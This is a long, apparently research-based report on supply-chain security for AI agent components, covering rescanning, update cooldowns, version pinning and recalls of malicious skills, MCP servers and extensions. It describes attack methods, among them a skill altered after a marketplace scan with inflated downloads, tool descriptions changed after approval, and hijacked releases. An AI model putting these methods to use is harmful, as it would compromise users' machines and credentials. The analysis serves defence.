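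Users cannot inspect a hosted server's files, so they have to check the tool descriptions it sends instead. The testing program behind *Exposed by Design* records each tool's name and input format. It requests the list again 30 seconds later, or after using a tool, and reports any difference that the server did not announce. That interval is too short to catch a change made weeks after approval, so an organisation would need to keep the approved list and compare it with the current one at every connection. It should also store the full text of each description, since the agent's model acts on that text.

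Advisories matter most for components that a scanner misses. For these components, the example's figure of 90 days in use assumes that the organisation acts on the outside report the day it appears. Comparing installed versions with new advisories weekly instead of daily adds three days to that time, and an organisation that never compares them may leave these components running indefinitely. The comparison is fast and produces few false alarms, so there is little reason not to run it daily and poll for recall notices just as often.

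Run-time monitoring can catch a component that every scanner has passed, because it tracks what the component does. But it usually detects harm only after it has begun, and it can raise false alarms. The closest measurement is Guo and colleagues' test of Packj's tracing mode, which runs an npm package and records its actions. Tracing caught 95.5% of the malicious packages but also flagged 4,656 of the 7,288 harmless ones. Monitoring an agent's daily work could be more or less accurate, because it would cover real tasks instead of a short test.

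Event-driven checks run only when a person or system detects the event. If a registry changes a file without giving it a new version number, or a notification fails to arrive, no check runs. A regular scan limits how long a missed change can go unchecked. The UK's Ministry of Justice asks for automatic scans on a regular schedule and an extra scan when a significant change makes it unwise to wait for the next one.

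### False alarms and reviewers' time

Every alert takes time to review. PyPI introduced a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues cite interviews in which PyPI's maintainers said they could spare about 20 minutes a week and needed about a minute for each alert.

The researchers then ran their own detector for 37 days on 91,949 packages from PyPI, of which 216 were known to be malicious. At a setting meant to flag one harmless package in 1,000, the detector caught 92 malicious packages and raised 81 false alarms. They also calculated the results for looser and stricter settings.

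| Share of harmless packages the setting may flag | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 29 hours a week |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 3 hours a week |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 33 minutes a week |
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 21 minutes a week |

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that the 0.1% setting fits the maintainers' time budget because its false alarms take only about 15 minutes a week to review. But reviewers also have to spend time on the correct alerts, since they can't know in advance which ones are false. When both are counted, only the strictest setting keeps weekly review time close to 20 minutes, and it misses almost two thirds of the malicious packages.

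A little more review time would catch many more malicious packages, up to a point. Moving from the 0.1% setting to the 1% setting catches another 88, with about nine minutes of review for each. Moving on to the 10% setting catches only 16 more, and each of those takes almost nine hours.

A company has far fewer packages to watch, so it can use a more sensitive setting. In a second trial over the same 37 days, the researchers checked 1,596 releases of the 584 Python packages that a multinational software company used in some of its products. With the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, which would take about nine minutes a week to review. Nobody attacked any of those packages during the trial, so the researchers could not measure a detection rate. It may differ from the 91% in the PyPI trial, because a hijacked release of an established package could be easier or harder to recognise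 than the malicious packages there.

One minute per alert is plausible for a quick decision about code. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 suspected malicious npm packages for their collection. This took about 287 hours in total, or 2.2 minutes per package for all three experts combined. The experts read only the passages that scanning tools had flagged. Reviewing a skill may take longer, because the reviewer must work out what an agent would do with the instructions. Even at one minute each, the 24,148 flagged skills on ClawHub would take about 400 hours.

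Scanning more often does not necessarily create more false alarms to review. If a scanner gives the same result each time it checks an unchanged file, it will keep missing the same bad files, but it will also repeat the same false alarms instead of raising new ones. A reviewer then needs to clear each wrongly flagged file only once, as long as the organisation stores the decision with the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does.

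Suppose a company has 200 acceptable skills and uses a scanner with the 81% specificity of ClawHub's language-model scanner. The first scan raises about 37 false alarms. If the company doesn't record which alarms it has dismissed, daily scans raise about 260 a week. If it does, and ten skills change each week, it can expect about two new false alarms a week, whether it scans daily or weekly. A scanner whose answers vary between runs would raise some more.

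### Intervals that official bodies set

Government rules set how often to scan for vulnerabilities, mainly to find software that lacks a known security update. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* sets different intervals for different types of software. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), from the US cloud-security programme FedRAMP, varies the intervals by certification class, from A (the least demanding) to D.

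| Body | What the scan covers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Online services | Daily |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Web browsers and their extensions, office software, email programs | Weekly |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Other applications, from the second of three maturity levels | Every two weeks |
| CISA | Networked devices of US civilian agencies | Every 14 days |
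| FedRAMP | Parts of a cloud service that are likely to drift from their intended state | 7 days to 3 months |
| FedRAMP | Parts that are not likely to drift | 1 to 6 months |
| FedRAMP | Samples of similar machines | 1 to 14 days |

The Australian intervals are based on the deadlines for installing updates. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2023) explains that the directorate generally set scanning at twice the frequency of patching. For example, organisations have two weeks to update browser extensions, so they scan for missing updates every week. This approach makes sense for known flaws, which a scanner with a current database should rarely miss, but it gives no reason to expect a weekly scan to find an unreported malicious skill within a week.

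The rules also do not fully cover agent components. The Australian list names browser extensions but not editor extensions, which would presumably count as other applications and need a scan every two weeks. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks* excludes short-lived systems, such as containers, and online software that a third party manages, so it would not cover many hosted MCP servers.

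Both agencies require organisations to look for equipment they didn't know they had. The CISA directive requires a search every seven days, according to SecurityWeek, and the Australian interval is two weeks. These searches find devices on a network, so they would not list the skills in a developer's folder. An organisation needs a separate inventory for those, and every later scan will miss any component the inventory omits.

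FedRAMP's new rules come closest to what agent components need. They apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They recommend regular intervals for checks and also advise providers to check samples of anything new or significantly changed. Providers must treat a failure of the scanning process as a vulnerability and fix it like any other.

Sorting by likelihood of drift also works for agent components. A hosted server or a self-updating extension can change at any time, so under FedRAMP's strictest class it would need a check at least every seven days. A skill pinned to an exact hash can't change unnoticed, so a monthly scan would be enough, plus another whenever the scanner gets new rules.

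## Deciding when to install updates

Pinning a skill to an exact hash prevents unnoticed changes, but it also blocks fixes. Automatic updates can deliver a security fix within hours, but they can deliver a hijacked release just as fast. A cooldown is a compromise in which the updating tool ignores a new release until it has been public for a set time, which gives people time to discover whether it is malicious.

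### A break-even calculation

Suppose a component has 50 ordinary releases and 2 security fixes a year. Suppose also that one ordinary release in 1,000 is malicious, and that people catch 80% of the malicious ones within seven days. A user who installs every release immediately can expect 0.05 malicious installs a year, or one every 20 years. Waiting seven days before installing each release avoids 80% of those, or 0.04 a year. It also delays both security fixes by a week, which leaves the user with a known flaw for 14 more days a year.

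break-even = added days with a known flaw / malicious installs avoided = 14 / 0.04 = 350 days

The cooldown therefore pays if one malicious install is worse than 350 days with a known flaw.

If a malicious install and an attack through the flaw would do equal damage, waiting out the cooldown is safer as long as attackers have less than about a 0.3% chance (1 in 350) of exploiting the flaw on any given day. The chance could easily be lower than that for a flaw in a skill that only reads local files, but it could be far higher for one in an internet-facing MCP server, especially just after disclosure. The Axios article *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that AI is shortening the time from disclosure to exploitation, and that organisations may have only hours to patch.

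The rate of malicious releases is the least certain number in the example. If it were one in 10,000, the break-even would be 3,500 days.

### How much a given delay would have stopped

The best evidence on how long to wait is *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages between 2018 and 2026. In each attack, someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known case lasted 2.5 days. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them. Waiting three days would have kept out 40, the same number as waiting seven. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

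Putting those shares into the example, in place of the 80%, gives different break-even points:

| Cooldown | Releases kept out, of 41 | Malicious installs avoided per year | Added days with a known flaw | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 0.044 | 2 | 46 days |
| 3 days | 40 | 0.049 | 6 | 123 days |
| 7 days | 40 | 0.049 | 14 | 287 days |

Most of the benefit of waiting to install an update comes from the first day. Extending the wait from one day to three is worthwhile only if a malicious install is worse than about 820 days with a known flaw, and extending it from three to seven adds no benefit in this sample.

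These figures assume that, without a cooldown, the user would install every release as soon as it appears. A user who checks for updates once a day has a 13% chance of encountering a release that is online for 3.1 hours, and one who checks once a month has a 0.4% chance. The many projects that install updates months late already get most of the protection of a cooldown, but they remain exposed to known flaws for a long time.

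Other, less careful counts support the same conclusion. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, looked at ten attacks. Eight of them had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), which criticizes cooldowns, quotes Woodruff's estimate that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one of the attacks.

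*Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists 21 widely reported incidents and concludes that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in 2 and made no difference in 8. Five of the 21 did not involve malicious packages on a registry, and excluding them leaves 11 blocked out of 16. But the 11 include an attack on tj-actions, a component for automated builds, in which attackers pointed an existing version label to malicious code. Users who relied on the label got that code without installing an update, so a delay would probably not have helped them. The listed durations are also rough. The list gives about a day for the August 2025 attack on the Nx packages, while the timestamps in *Dependency cooldowns* put it at four to five hours.

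All of these lists leave out attacks that nobody has found, so they make short delays look better than they are.

Agent components have a worse record than npm packages so far. A seven-day wait would have kept out the tampered Claude Code extension, which lasted 11 hours, but not postmark-mcp (eight days) or the cloned Paperclip skills (22 days). If people caught only 40% of malicious releases within a week, the original break-even would double to 700 days.

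The Paperclip case also shows that a cooldown has to restart whenever any file changes. The skills became malicious six days after their first listing, so a seven-day cooldown counted from that listing would have ended one day into the attack. The date of each change has to come from somebody other than the author, because many skills come straight from Git repositories, where authors can put any date they like on a change. Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions uses the date of the underlying code change instead, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes immediately, as *package managers need to cool down* points out.

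Users can keep the wait short if they also check how each release was published. Since November 2025, pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has had an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier release of the same package. For example, it would block a version uploaded by hand if earlier ones carried a signed record of the project's automated build. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that outlasted a one-day cooldown, so the rule and the cooldown together would have stopped all 41.

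However, the rule blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. In 15 of the 17 flagged cases, the attackers could also have bypassed the rule by adding the missing evidence themselves.

### Letting security fixes through

Dependabot and several other tools let security fixes skip the wait. In the example, this removes the 14 added days and still avoids 0.04 installs, so the cooldown delays only new features and ordinary bug fixes.

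An exemption from the waiting period needs a trigger, usually a published advisory. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Dependabot also switches off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn that would block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package when the installed version has an advisory against it or the publisher has retired that version.

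*on dependency cooldowns* describes how an attacker could try to set off the trigger by taking over a package, publishing a malicious version, and then obtaining a CVE for an older version so that users hurry to update. If a share *q* of malicious releases got through this way, the cooldown would avoid 0.04 × (1 − *q*) malicious installs a year instead of 0.04. Even if every attacker succeeded, users would be no worse off than with no cooldown. With *q* at 10%, the exemption lets in 0.004 extra malicious installs a year and avoids 14 days with a known flaw. The exemption is worth keeping unless a malicious install is more than 3,500 times as bad as a day with a known flaw.

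An attacker who already controls a package could also wait for a real advisory. If the tool then lifts the cooldown for the whole package, the attacker can publish a newer version right after the fix, and users may receive that one instead. The defence is to exempt only the version listed as fixed in the advisory. Santos-Grueiro gives the same advice for pnpm's rule on proof of origin, which blocked a legitimate release of axios, a package for making web requests. Exempting all of axios in response would also have let in the attacker's next release on the same version line. About 290 public repositories exempt whole packages in this way.

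The 14 days in the example may be too many even without an exemption. For npm flaws, the fix usually precedes the advisory, by a median of 19 days in the data from Robinson and colleagues. In more than half of those cases, a seven-day cooldown would have ended before the public heard of the flaw. (Attackers who read the code changes could still learn of it sooner.)

Exempting security fixes from the waiting period will often have no effect for agent components. Most weaknesses in MCP servers have no public record, so their fixes look like ordinary releases and are delayed like any other.

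### How many projects wait

Few projects adopted cooldowns when they first became available. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 active projects with a usable Dependabot configuration, drawn from the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) set a cooldown, and none permanently removed it. Of the 92 adoptions with a known reason, 83 were at least partly for security.

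The most common delay was seven days, used in 64.3% of the settings with a general delay. Projects may have chosen it because of a security tool's default rather than because they had worked out that it was best. At least 43 of the 135 adoptions followed a warning from a tool that checks configurations for security problems, such as zizmor, which by default warns about any delay shorter than seven days. Tanaka and colleagues also counted six increases to existing general delays, all from three or four days to seven, and no decreases.

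In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates, so projects now have to opt out instead of in. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies the three days with a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, apparently the same 21 described above. The two sources therefore give the three-day wait less support than two independent reviews would, although Santos-Grueiro's data fit it well.

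Support in other tools has spread quickly. The table draws mainly on *package managers need to cool down*.

| Tool | Cooldown support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| pnpm | One day by default since version 11 |
| npm, Yarn, Bun, Deno (JavaScript) | Available if the user sets it |
| pip, uv, Poetry (Python) | Available if the user sets it |
| Bundler (Ruby), Hex (Elixir) | Available if the user sets it |
| Visual Studio Code extensions | Two hours by default, adjustable |
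| Snyk's automatic updates | 21 days, not adjustable |
| Cargo (Rust) | Experimental |
| Go, Composer (PHP), NuGet (.NET), Dart | Under discussion |
| Maven, Gradle (Java), Swift | No known proposal |

A cooldown setting does not always delay installation. By default, pnpm still installs a release newer than the cooldown allows if no older one fits the request, unless the user has set the cooldown explicitly. In Visual Studio Code, the delay applies to automatic updates, but not to new installations or updates started with the "Update" button. An outdated tool may also ignore the setting, as an old version of pnpm did in an Nx compromise that *package manager trends* (2026) mentions.

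A cooldown in npm or uv can cover a local MCP server that comes as a package, provided the user sets it for the whole machine, not just for one project. It does not cover a skill that the agent copies from GitHub.

### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install updates right away. Those early users act as unpaid testers. The registry removes malware after it has hit them, so those who waited never install it. On this view, if everybody waited a week, the malware would go unnoticed for a week and then reach everybody. *on dependency cooldowns* adds that past attacks happened when targets updated quickly, and nobody knows how attackers would adapt if targets waited.

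In carlana's forum thread about the free-rider essay, Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says they rely on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. He points out that scanning firms, not victims, detected recent malware in the packages Trivy and LiteLLM. Scanners can download a release and analyse it, or run it in isolation, without anyone using it for real work. The quick reports of the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages fit this account.

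The reply does not cover every attack. Someone found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in Linux, after five weeks because a system was running slower than expected, so the discovery depended on somebody running the software. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that scanners such as its own GuardDog find malicious packages only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves.

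Still, the objection defeats the case for waiting only if almost all quick discoveries depend on victims. If a quarter of them did, and everybody used a seven-day cooldown, the loss would be real but modest. The malicious installs avoided in the original example would fall from 0.04 to 0.03 a year, and the break-even would rise from 350 days to 467.

The objection is stronger for skills. If no one is checking new releases effectively, as seems to have happened with the cloned Paperclip skills, waiting a week only delays the harm by a week.

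*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examined it, then offer it to the public. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing distribution. A queue protects people who never configured a cooldown and people who install a package by hand outside their project's settings. It also gives maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, is testing an optional 48-hour hold.

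A queue must still let security fixes through faster, and attackers could abuse this as they could a cooldown's exemption. A queue would also be harder to build for skills, because many skill registries only list files that users then fetch from GitHub. The registry would have to serve its own reviewed copy or, as Anthropic's community marketplace does, tie each listing to an exact version of the source.

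### What a pin does not hold still

Pinning a version acts as a cooldown that lasts until somebody changes the version by hand. It protects against a malicious update only if everything that runs is pinned, and often some of it isn't.

Most packages depend on other packages, which depend on still others. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for npm packages and GitHub projects, once with the projects' own settings and once with every direct dependency pinned. They counted the "floating" dependencies, those that npm would automatically update to a newer version.

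| Average per project | Own settings | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies | 432 | 428 |
| Packages with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of ways a malicious update could get in, because nearly all the floating dependencies were indirect. In projects with more than 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects, pinning increased the number. A pinned version may be incompatible with other packages that need the same dependency, so npm installs extra copies, which can bring floating dependencies of their own. The simulation assumes that nobody updates the pinned versions for a year, so a team that updates them regularly would have fewer vulnerable packages than the table suggests.

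A lock file records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, which keeps an application's dependencies from changing between installations. But npm ignores a package's lock file when somebody installs that package. A user who starts a local MCP server by naming a package and an exact version therefore pins the server's own code but not its dependencies, which can still change at the next installation.

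Skills can also get around version pinning by downloading code when they run, as the "local-mcp" package did. Li and colleagues note that this code can become malicious while the skill's own files stay the same. Users can't pin a hosted server, because its developer decides which version runs. In both cases, users have to rely on other protections, such as restricting what the component can access.

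Someone also has to update pinned versions. Dependabot proposes updates for files in a repository, but *YUL* (2026) points out that such scheduled tools detect an outdated dependency only after a developer has uploaded it. The project then runs on the old version until the developer merges the update. If an agent component exists only on one person's laptop, the tool will never propose an update for it.

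### Updating one component at a time

Exempting a single security fix requires a platform that can update one component without changing the others. Agent platforms differ a good deal in this ability.

Orca Security tested a prominent marketplace for agent skills and found that its update command updated every installed skill at once. Users could not pin a skill to a version, update only one, or review the changes first. A user with 20 skills who needed a fix for one also had to install the newest versions of the other 19. If one in 1,000 current versions were malicious, updating all 20 skills instead of one would raise the chance of installing a malicious version from 0.1% to about 2%.

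The marketplace scanned a skill when it was first listed and again only when it became popular. Orca's researchers published a harmless skill, altered it after the scan, and inflated its download count with automated requests. Real users then installed the altered version while the marketplace still displayed the clean result from the first scan. The researchers' code reported only each machine's address and name, but a bulk update could have delivered more harmful code to everyone who already had the skill.

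Claude Code gives users more control over when updates are installed, because third-party plugin marketplaces don't update automatically by default. But in the community marketplace, whoever runs the catalogue chooses each plugin's version. Users of local MCP servers have the most direct control, because each server has its own entry in the agent's configuration, where they can change its version without changing the others.

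On a platform that updates everything together, a user can keep reviewed copies of skills in a private repository and replace them one at a time. This lets the user set a cooldown of any length, but someone then has to check the originals for fixes. Otherwise the copies will go out of date, as most copied skills already do.

### When the fix itself breaks something

Waiting also protects against honest mistakes. Tanaka and colleagues report that Renovate, another automatic updating tool, introduced its delay in 2019 for this reason rather than to stop attacks. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, so a project's build could break if it adopted a new version at once and the publisher then withdrew it. Tanaka and colleagues also cite studies of Java packages in which even minor releases and small patches contained changes that broke other software.

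Waiting to update may prevent breakages more often than it prevents malicious installs. Suppose that 2% of the 50 ordinary releases break something important, and that maintainers fix half of those within a week. A seven-day cooldown then avoids one breakage every two years, compared with one malicious install every 25 years. Most breakages do far less damage than stolen credentials, but a failed update to a component that many agents rely on can stop work across a company.

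The balance is different for security fixes. At the same rates, installing the year's two fixes immediately causes 0.02 avoidable breakages, while delaying each by a week adds 14 days with a known flaw. Waiting is better only if one breakage does more harm than 700 days with a known flaw, which is almost never the case when attackers are already using the flaw.

Installing fixes quickly leaves less time to test them, and the number of fixes is growing. Axios reports that Microsoft released fixes for a record number of vulnerabilities, more than 600, in July 2026. Fixes to MCP servers can be risky to rush because they are often large and, as the study of 53 MCP flaws found, do not always work.

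An organisation can limit the damage by installing a fix in stages. With 1,000 installations, it might update 50 and watch them for four hours before updating the other 950. The pause adds about 158 install-days of exposure to the flaw, compared with 7,000 if all 1,000 waited a week. If the fix breaks the component on the first 50, going back to the old version restores the flaw. It may then be safer to switch off the component until a better release arrives, since an agent can often do without one skill for a few hours.

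## Recalling a component that is already installed

A recall stops a component from running and removes it wherever it is installed. It has to work without an update, because a malicious component usually has no honest author to release one. A registry can seldom complete a recall it starts, because delisting a component does not remove installed copies.

### The steps and who can take them

| Step | Local component | Hosted component |
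|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the affected versions | The finder, publisher or registry publishes file hashes; users and administrators compare their copies | The operator knows which code ran when; users have only the address, their connection dates and any saved tool descriptions |
| 2. Stop new installs | The registry and whoever hosts the files | The operator or its hosting company; catalogues can hide the address |
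| 3. Notify other catalogues | The registry or the finder | The registry or the finder |
| 4. Disable running copies | The user, an administrator, or the maker of the agent or editor if it has a remote switch | The operator for everybody; a user or administrator by disconnecting |
| 5. Remove what the component left behind | The user or an administrator | The operator for data on its servers; users for anything saved on their side |
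| 6. Replace exposed credentials | Their owner, or the service that issued them | The owner of each connected account, or the service behind it |
| 7. Confirm removal | The user or an administrator, by checking the machine again | The account owner, by checking that the old access no longer works |

An honest operator of a hosted component can end every user's exposure to it at once. If the operator is the attacker, each user has to disconnect separately, and nobody can make the operator delete the data it has taken.

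Stopping new installs comes early in the list because they add victims while the other steps are under way. Users requested the tampered Claude Code extension from Cursor at a rate that could have added up to about 450 victims for every extra hour it stayed online.

Issuing new credentials comes late in the recall because the malicious component could steal any key issued while it is still running. An organisation can revoke the old keys immediately, accept the interruption, and issue new ones later from a clean machine.

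### Identifying the bad copies

Clean and tampered copies of the Claude Code extension could have the same identifier and version number, so the only way to tell which one a user had was to check its contents. Cursor got the hashes wrong at first.

Cursor's original notice gave one hash for Macs and one for Windows, both labelled 2.1.313. On 30 October Cursor corrected the list to four hashes, two for each affected version, as the Japanese edition of the notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, shows. The corrected notice lists the original Windows hash under version 2.1.312 and omits the original Mac hash. A company that had searched only for the first two hashes would have missed three of the four packages on the corrected list, so it needed to read the notice again the next day.

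Those hashes are for the package as downloaded. The editor unpacks it into a folder, where no file matches the package hash, so a search of installed copies needs hashes of the individual files or some distinctive text from them. Cursor had also published the attacker's server address and the label on the attacker's login key, both of which appear in the extension's main file. Searching every copy of that file for either one would have found both bad versions, even with the wrong hashes.

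The same name can also refer to different components in different registries. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor installed a malicious extension while importing their extensions from Visual Studio Code. The extension they had in Visual Studio Code was harmless, but somebody else had claimed its name on Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why a recall notice should name the registry as well as the component.

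### What the official MCP Registry removes

The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code. A listing points to a package on a site such as npm, PyPI or Docker, or to the address of a hosted server, so removing the listing leaves the server in place.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove illegal content (including hacking tools), malware, spam and servers that don't work. They don't remove servers for being buggy, duplicating another server or having security vulnerabilities. According to the policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The rules may change because the registry is still in preview.

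The maintainers remove a server by setting its status to "deleted". Anyone can still read its metadata through the registry's public interface, except in extreme cases where the maintainers overwrite or erase it, for example because the metadata itself is unlawful. Other catalogues copy their listings from the registry, and the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* advises them to keep each server's status up to date. It adds that they may prefer to drop deleted servers, but does not require this.

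Keeping a deleted server's metadata lets catalogue operators see that it was marked as deleted, so they don't have to guess why the listing vanished. Investigators can look up which package the server used, and researchers can count removals that would otherwise be missing from their data. However, software that reads the listing but ignores the status could go on offering the server, and the installation would succeed for as long as the package stayed on npm.

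The decision to keep vulnerable servers is more contentious. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an early discussion of the registry's design, a maintainer argued that the sites that host malicious code are responsible for removing it, and said the project had no long-term staff for this work. Delisting servers for accidental flaws has further practical drawbacks. Judging by the warnings Kraishan checked by hand, a registry that delisted every server a simple scanner flagged for command injection would be wrong about five times out of six. It would also remove the listing where users could find the repaired version.

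The first argument against this is that hosted servers are not distributed through npm or PyPI, so if the operator is malicious or has lost interest, the registry is the one place that many catalogues have in common. Some flaws will also never be fixed, and a server with a confirmed flaw and no active maintainer then stays listed indefinitely and looks like any other.

In the same discussion, a member of the team behind NuGet and Microsoft's Visual Studio marketplace objected for a different reason. They argued that trustworthiness is one of the main things a public registry can offer, but that this registry and the catalogues that copy it are "collectively responsible" for it, so one slow catalogue can delay a removal. The maintainer admitted that the project's approach might be naive and agreed that it probably needed some central way to manage removals.

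Leaving removal to the code hosts makes sense for malicious packages if the hosts act quickly, but much less sense for hosted servers. For confirmed flaws, a warning would be better than removal or silence, and the registry already has most of what it would need to issue one. Its status field can be set to "deprecated", and its data format lets other catalogues attach the results and date of a security scan.

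### How long a notice takes to arrive

Every catalogue between the registry and the user adds a delay. A program that checks every *T* hours detects a change after *T*/2 hours on average and *T* hours at worst. If a catalogue checks the registry every 24 hours and the user's client checks the catalogue every 24 hours, each adds 12 hours on average, so a notice takes an average of 24 hours, and up to 48, to reach the client.

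| Catalogue checks every | Client checks every | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The Model Context Protocol project expects catalogues to check the registry at regular intervals, such as once an hour. For a client that checks once a day, the average delay is then 12.5 hours, roughly half what it would be if the catalogue also checked daily. The client accounts for 12 of those hours, so a catalogue that checked the registry every minute would shorten the average delay by less than half an hour.

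The 24-hour average applies if the catalogue's and client's schedules are unrelated. If the catalogue checks at 2 am each day and the client at 3 am, a notice takes 13 hours on average to reach the client. Moving the client's check to 1 am raises the average to 35 hours, because each notice then reaches the catalogue an hour after the client has checked.

The registry does not guarantee its uptime, and when a check fails, the catalogue has to wait a full interval for the next one. If one in ten daily checks fails, the average delay grows by 2.7 hours. Frequent checks can be small because a catalogue can request only the servers updated since a given time.

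This all assumes that the client checks the catalogue again after installation. If it reads the catalogue only when somebody wants to install something, existing users never get the notice.

A security tool can shorten the chain by reading a public database of bad components. OSV's *MAL-2025-191159* (2025), for example, records an Open VSX extension that stole credentials and gave an attacker remote access. It names the extension and the registry in a form that a program can compare with a list of installed extensions. A tool that checked the database daily would find a new record an average of 12 hours after it was published. It would also have to reread old records, since OSV changed this one a week after publishing it.

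A notice is useful even after a component has stolen credentials, because a user who learns of the theft sooner can revoke them before the attacker has used them all.

### Copies that outlast a delisting

Registries often treat an incident as over once their own listings are clean. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) describes how criminals used leaked publishing tokens to upload malicious extensions to the foundation's registry, Open VSX. The foundation removed the extensions, revoked the tokens and declared the incident "fully contained and closed" on 21 October because it saw no continuing compromise and no malicious extensions left on the platform. Users who still had one of the extensions installed remained exposed.

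The foundation thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of people affected, because bots had inflated the count. But even a correct download count could not show how many copies were still running on 21 October.

Copies can also survive on servers that still distribute them. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, measured this for Go, a programming language whose packages are called modules. Most modules are hosted on GitHub, but developers usually download them through a proxy that Google runs. The proxy keeps its own copy of each version, including malicious ones, so that a project can always be rebuilt from the same code.

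The attackers had copied legitimate modules, added code that ran as soon as a program imported them, and republished them under new accounts. Bae and Yagemann found 2,289 malicious versions that had reached the proxy. The GitHub repositories for 74 of these had disappeared by June 2025, but the proxy still served all 74 versions in July.

In the same study, the researchers had downloaded 1,577 (99.4%) of the 1,586 malicious versions whose repositories were gone in August through the proxy in July. Some of those repositories may still have existed in July, and at least nine almost certainly did, because the researchers' program had fetched those versions from GitHub itself. The 99.4% therefore shows that nearly all of the modules had reached the proxy, but it doesn't show that the proxy kept serving them after GitHub's copies vanished. The 74 do show that, though they all come from a single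 campaign.

After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still live, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy, or 60% of those in the study. The two organisations had to act separately. The researchers recommend a public, machine-readable record of the module, version and time of each removal, so that anyone running a recall could see which copies were left.

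They also found that the size of the attack was hard to work out from GitHub. Their manual search there had missed 83% of the versions that reached the proxy. By August, 69% of those versions had no repository left to inspect. An investigator therefore needs to save the files and list the affected versions before asking for a takedown.

PyPI has a similar problem with mirrors, where earlier work found that most of a sample of malicious packages were still available after their discovery. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in a search of six large mirrors.

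| Mirror | Malicious packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,225 | 1,650 |
| Douban | 1,219 | 1,649 |
| Tsinghua | 1,039 | 2,010 |
| BFSU | 1,034 | 2,005 |
| Huawei | 2 | 5 |
| Aliyun | 1 | 3 |

The total is the sum of these rows, so it counts a package once for every mirror that held it. Tencent and Douban have almost identical counts, and so do Tsinghua and BFSU, which suggests that the mirrors in each pair held much the same packages. If so, the number of different packages is probably no more than about 2,300 and could be as low as 1,225.

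Huawei and Aliyun held almost none, so it is evidently possible to keep a mirror nearly free of them. The other mirrors may have copied new packages from PyPI without copying its deletions. Tsinghua and Tencent removed theirs after the researchers notified them. Guo and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2024, so the mirrors may have changed since.

The surviving packages had more than 200,000 downloads, or about 44 per package on each mirror. That is few enough that automated programs could account for many of the downloads.

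The Cursor attack was the reverse of these cases. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the tampered files were on the cache that served its marketplace and were never in Open VSX, the source, so cleaning Open VSX would not have removed them. In all three ecosystems, the recall had to reach the servers that distributed the files, whatever the original source contained.

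### Disabling copies from a distance

Notices work only on people who read them. Some platforms can also disable a component on users' machines without waiting for anyone to act.

| Platform | What happens to an installed copy |
|---|---|
| Firefox | Mozilla can block an extension, which disables it; in less serious cases the user may turn it back on |
| Chrome | The browser disables extensions that Google marks as malware and warns about others that have left its store |
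| Visual Studio Code | The editor uninstalls extensions on Microsoft's block list |
| Cursor in October 2026 | Users received notices and cleanup scripts to run themselves |
| Official MCP Registry | Nothing, unless another catalogue or client acts on the "deleted" status |

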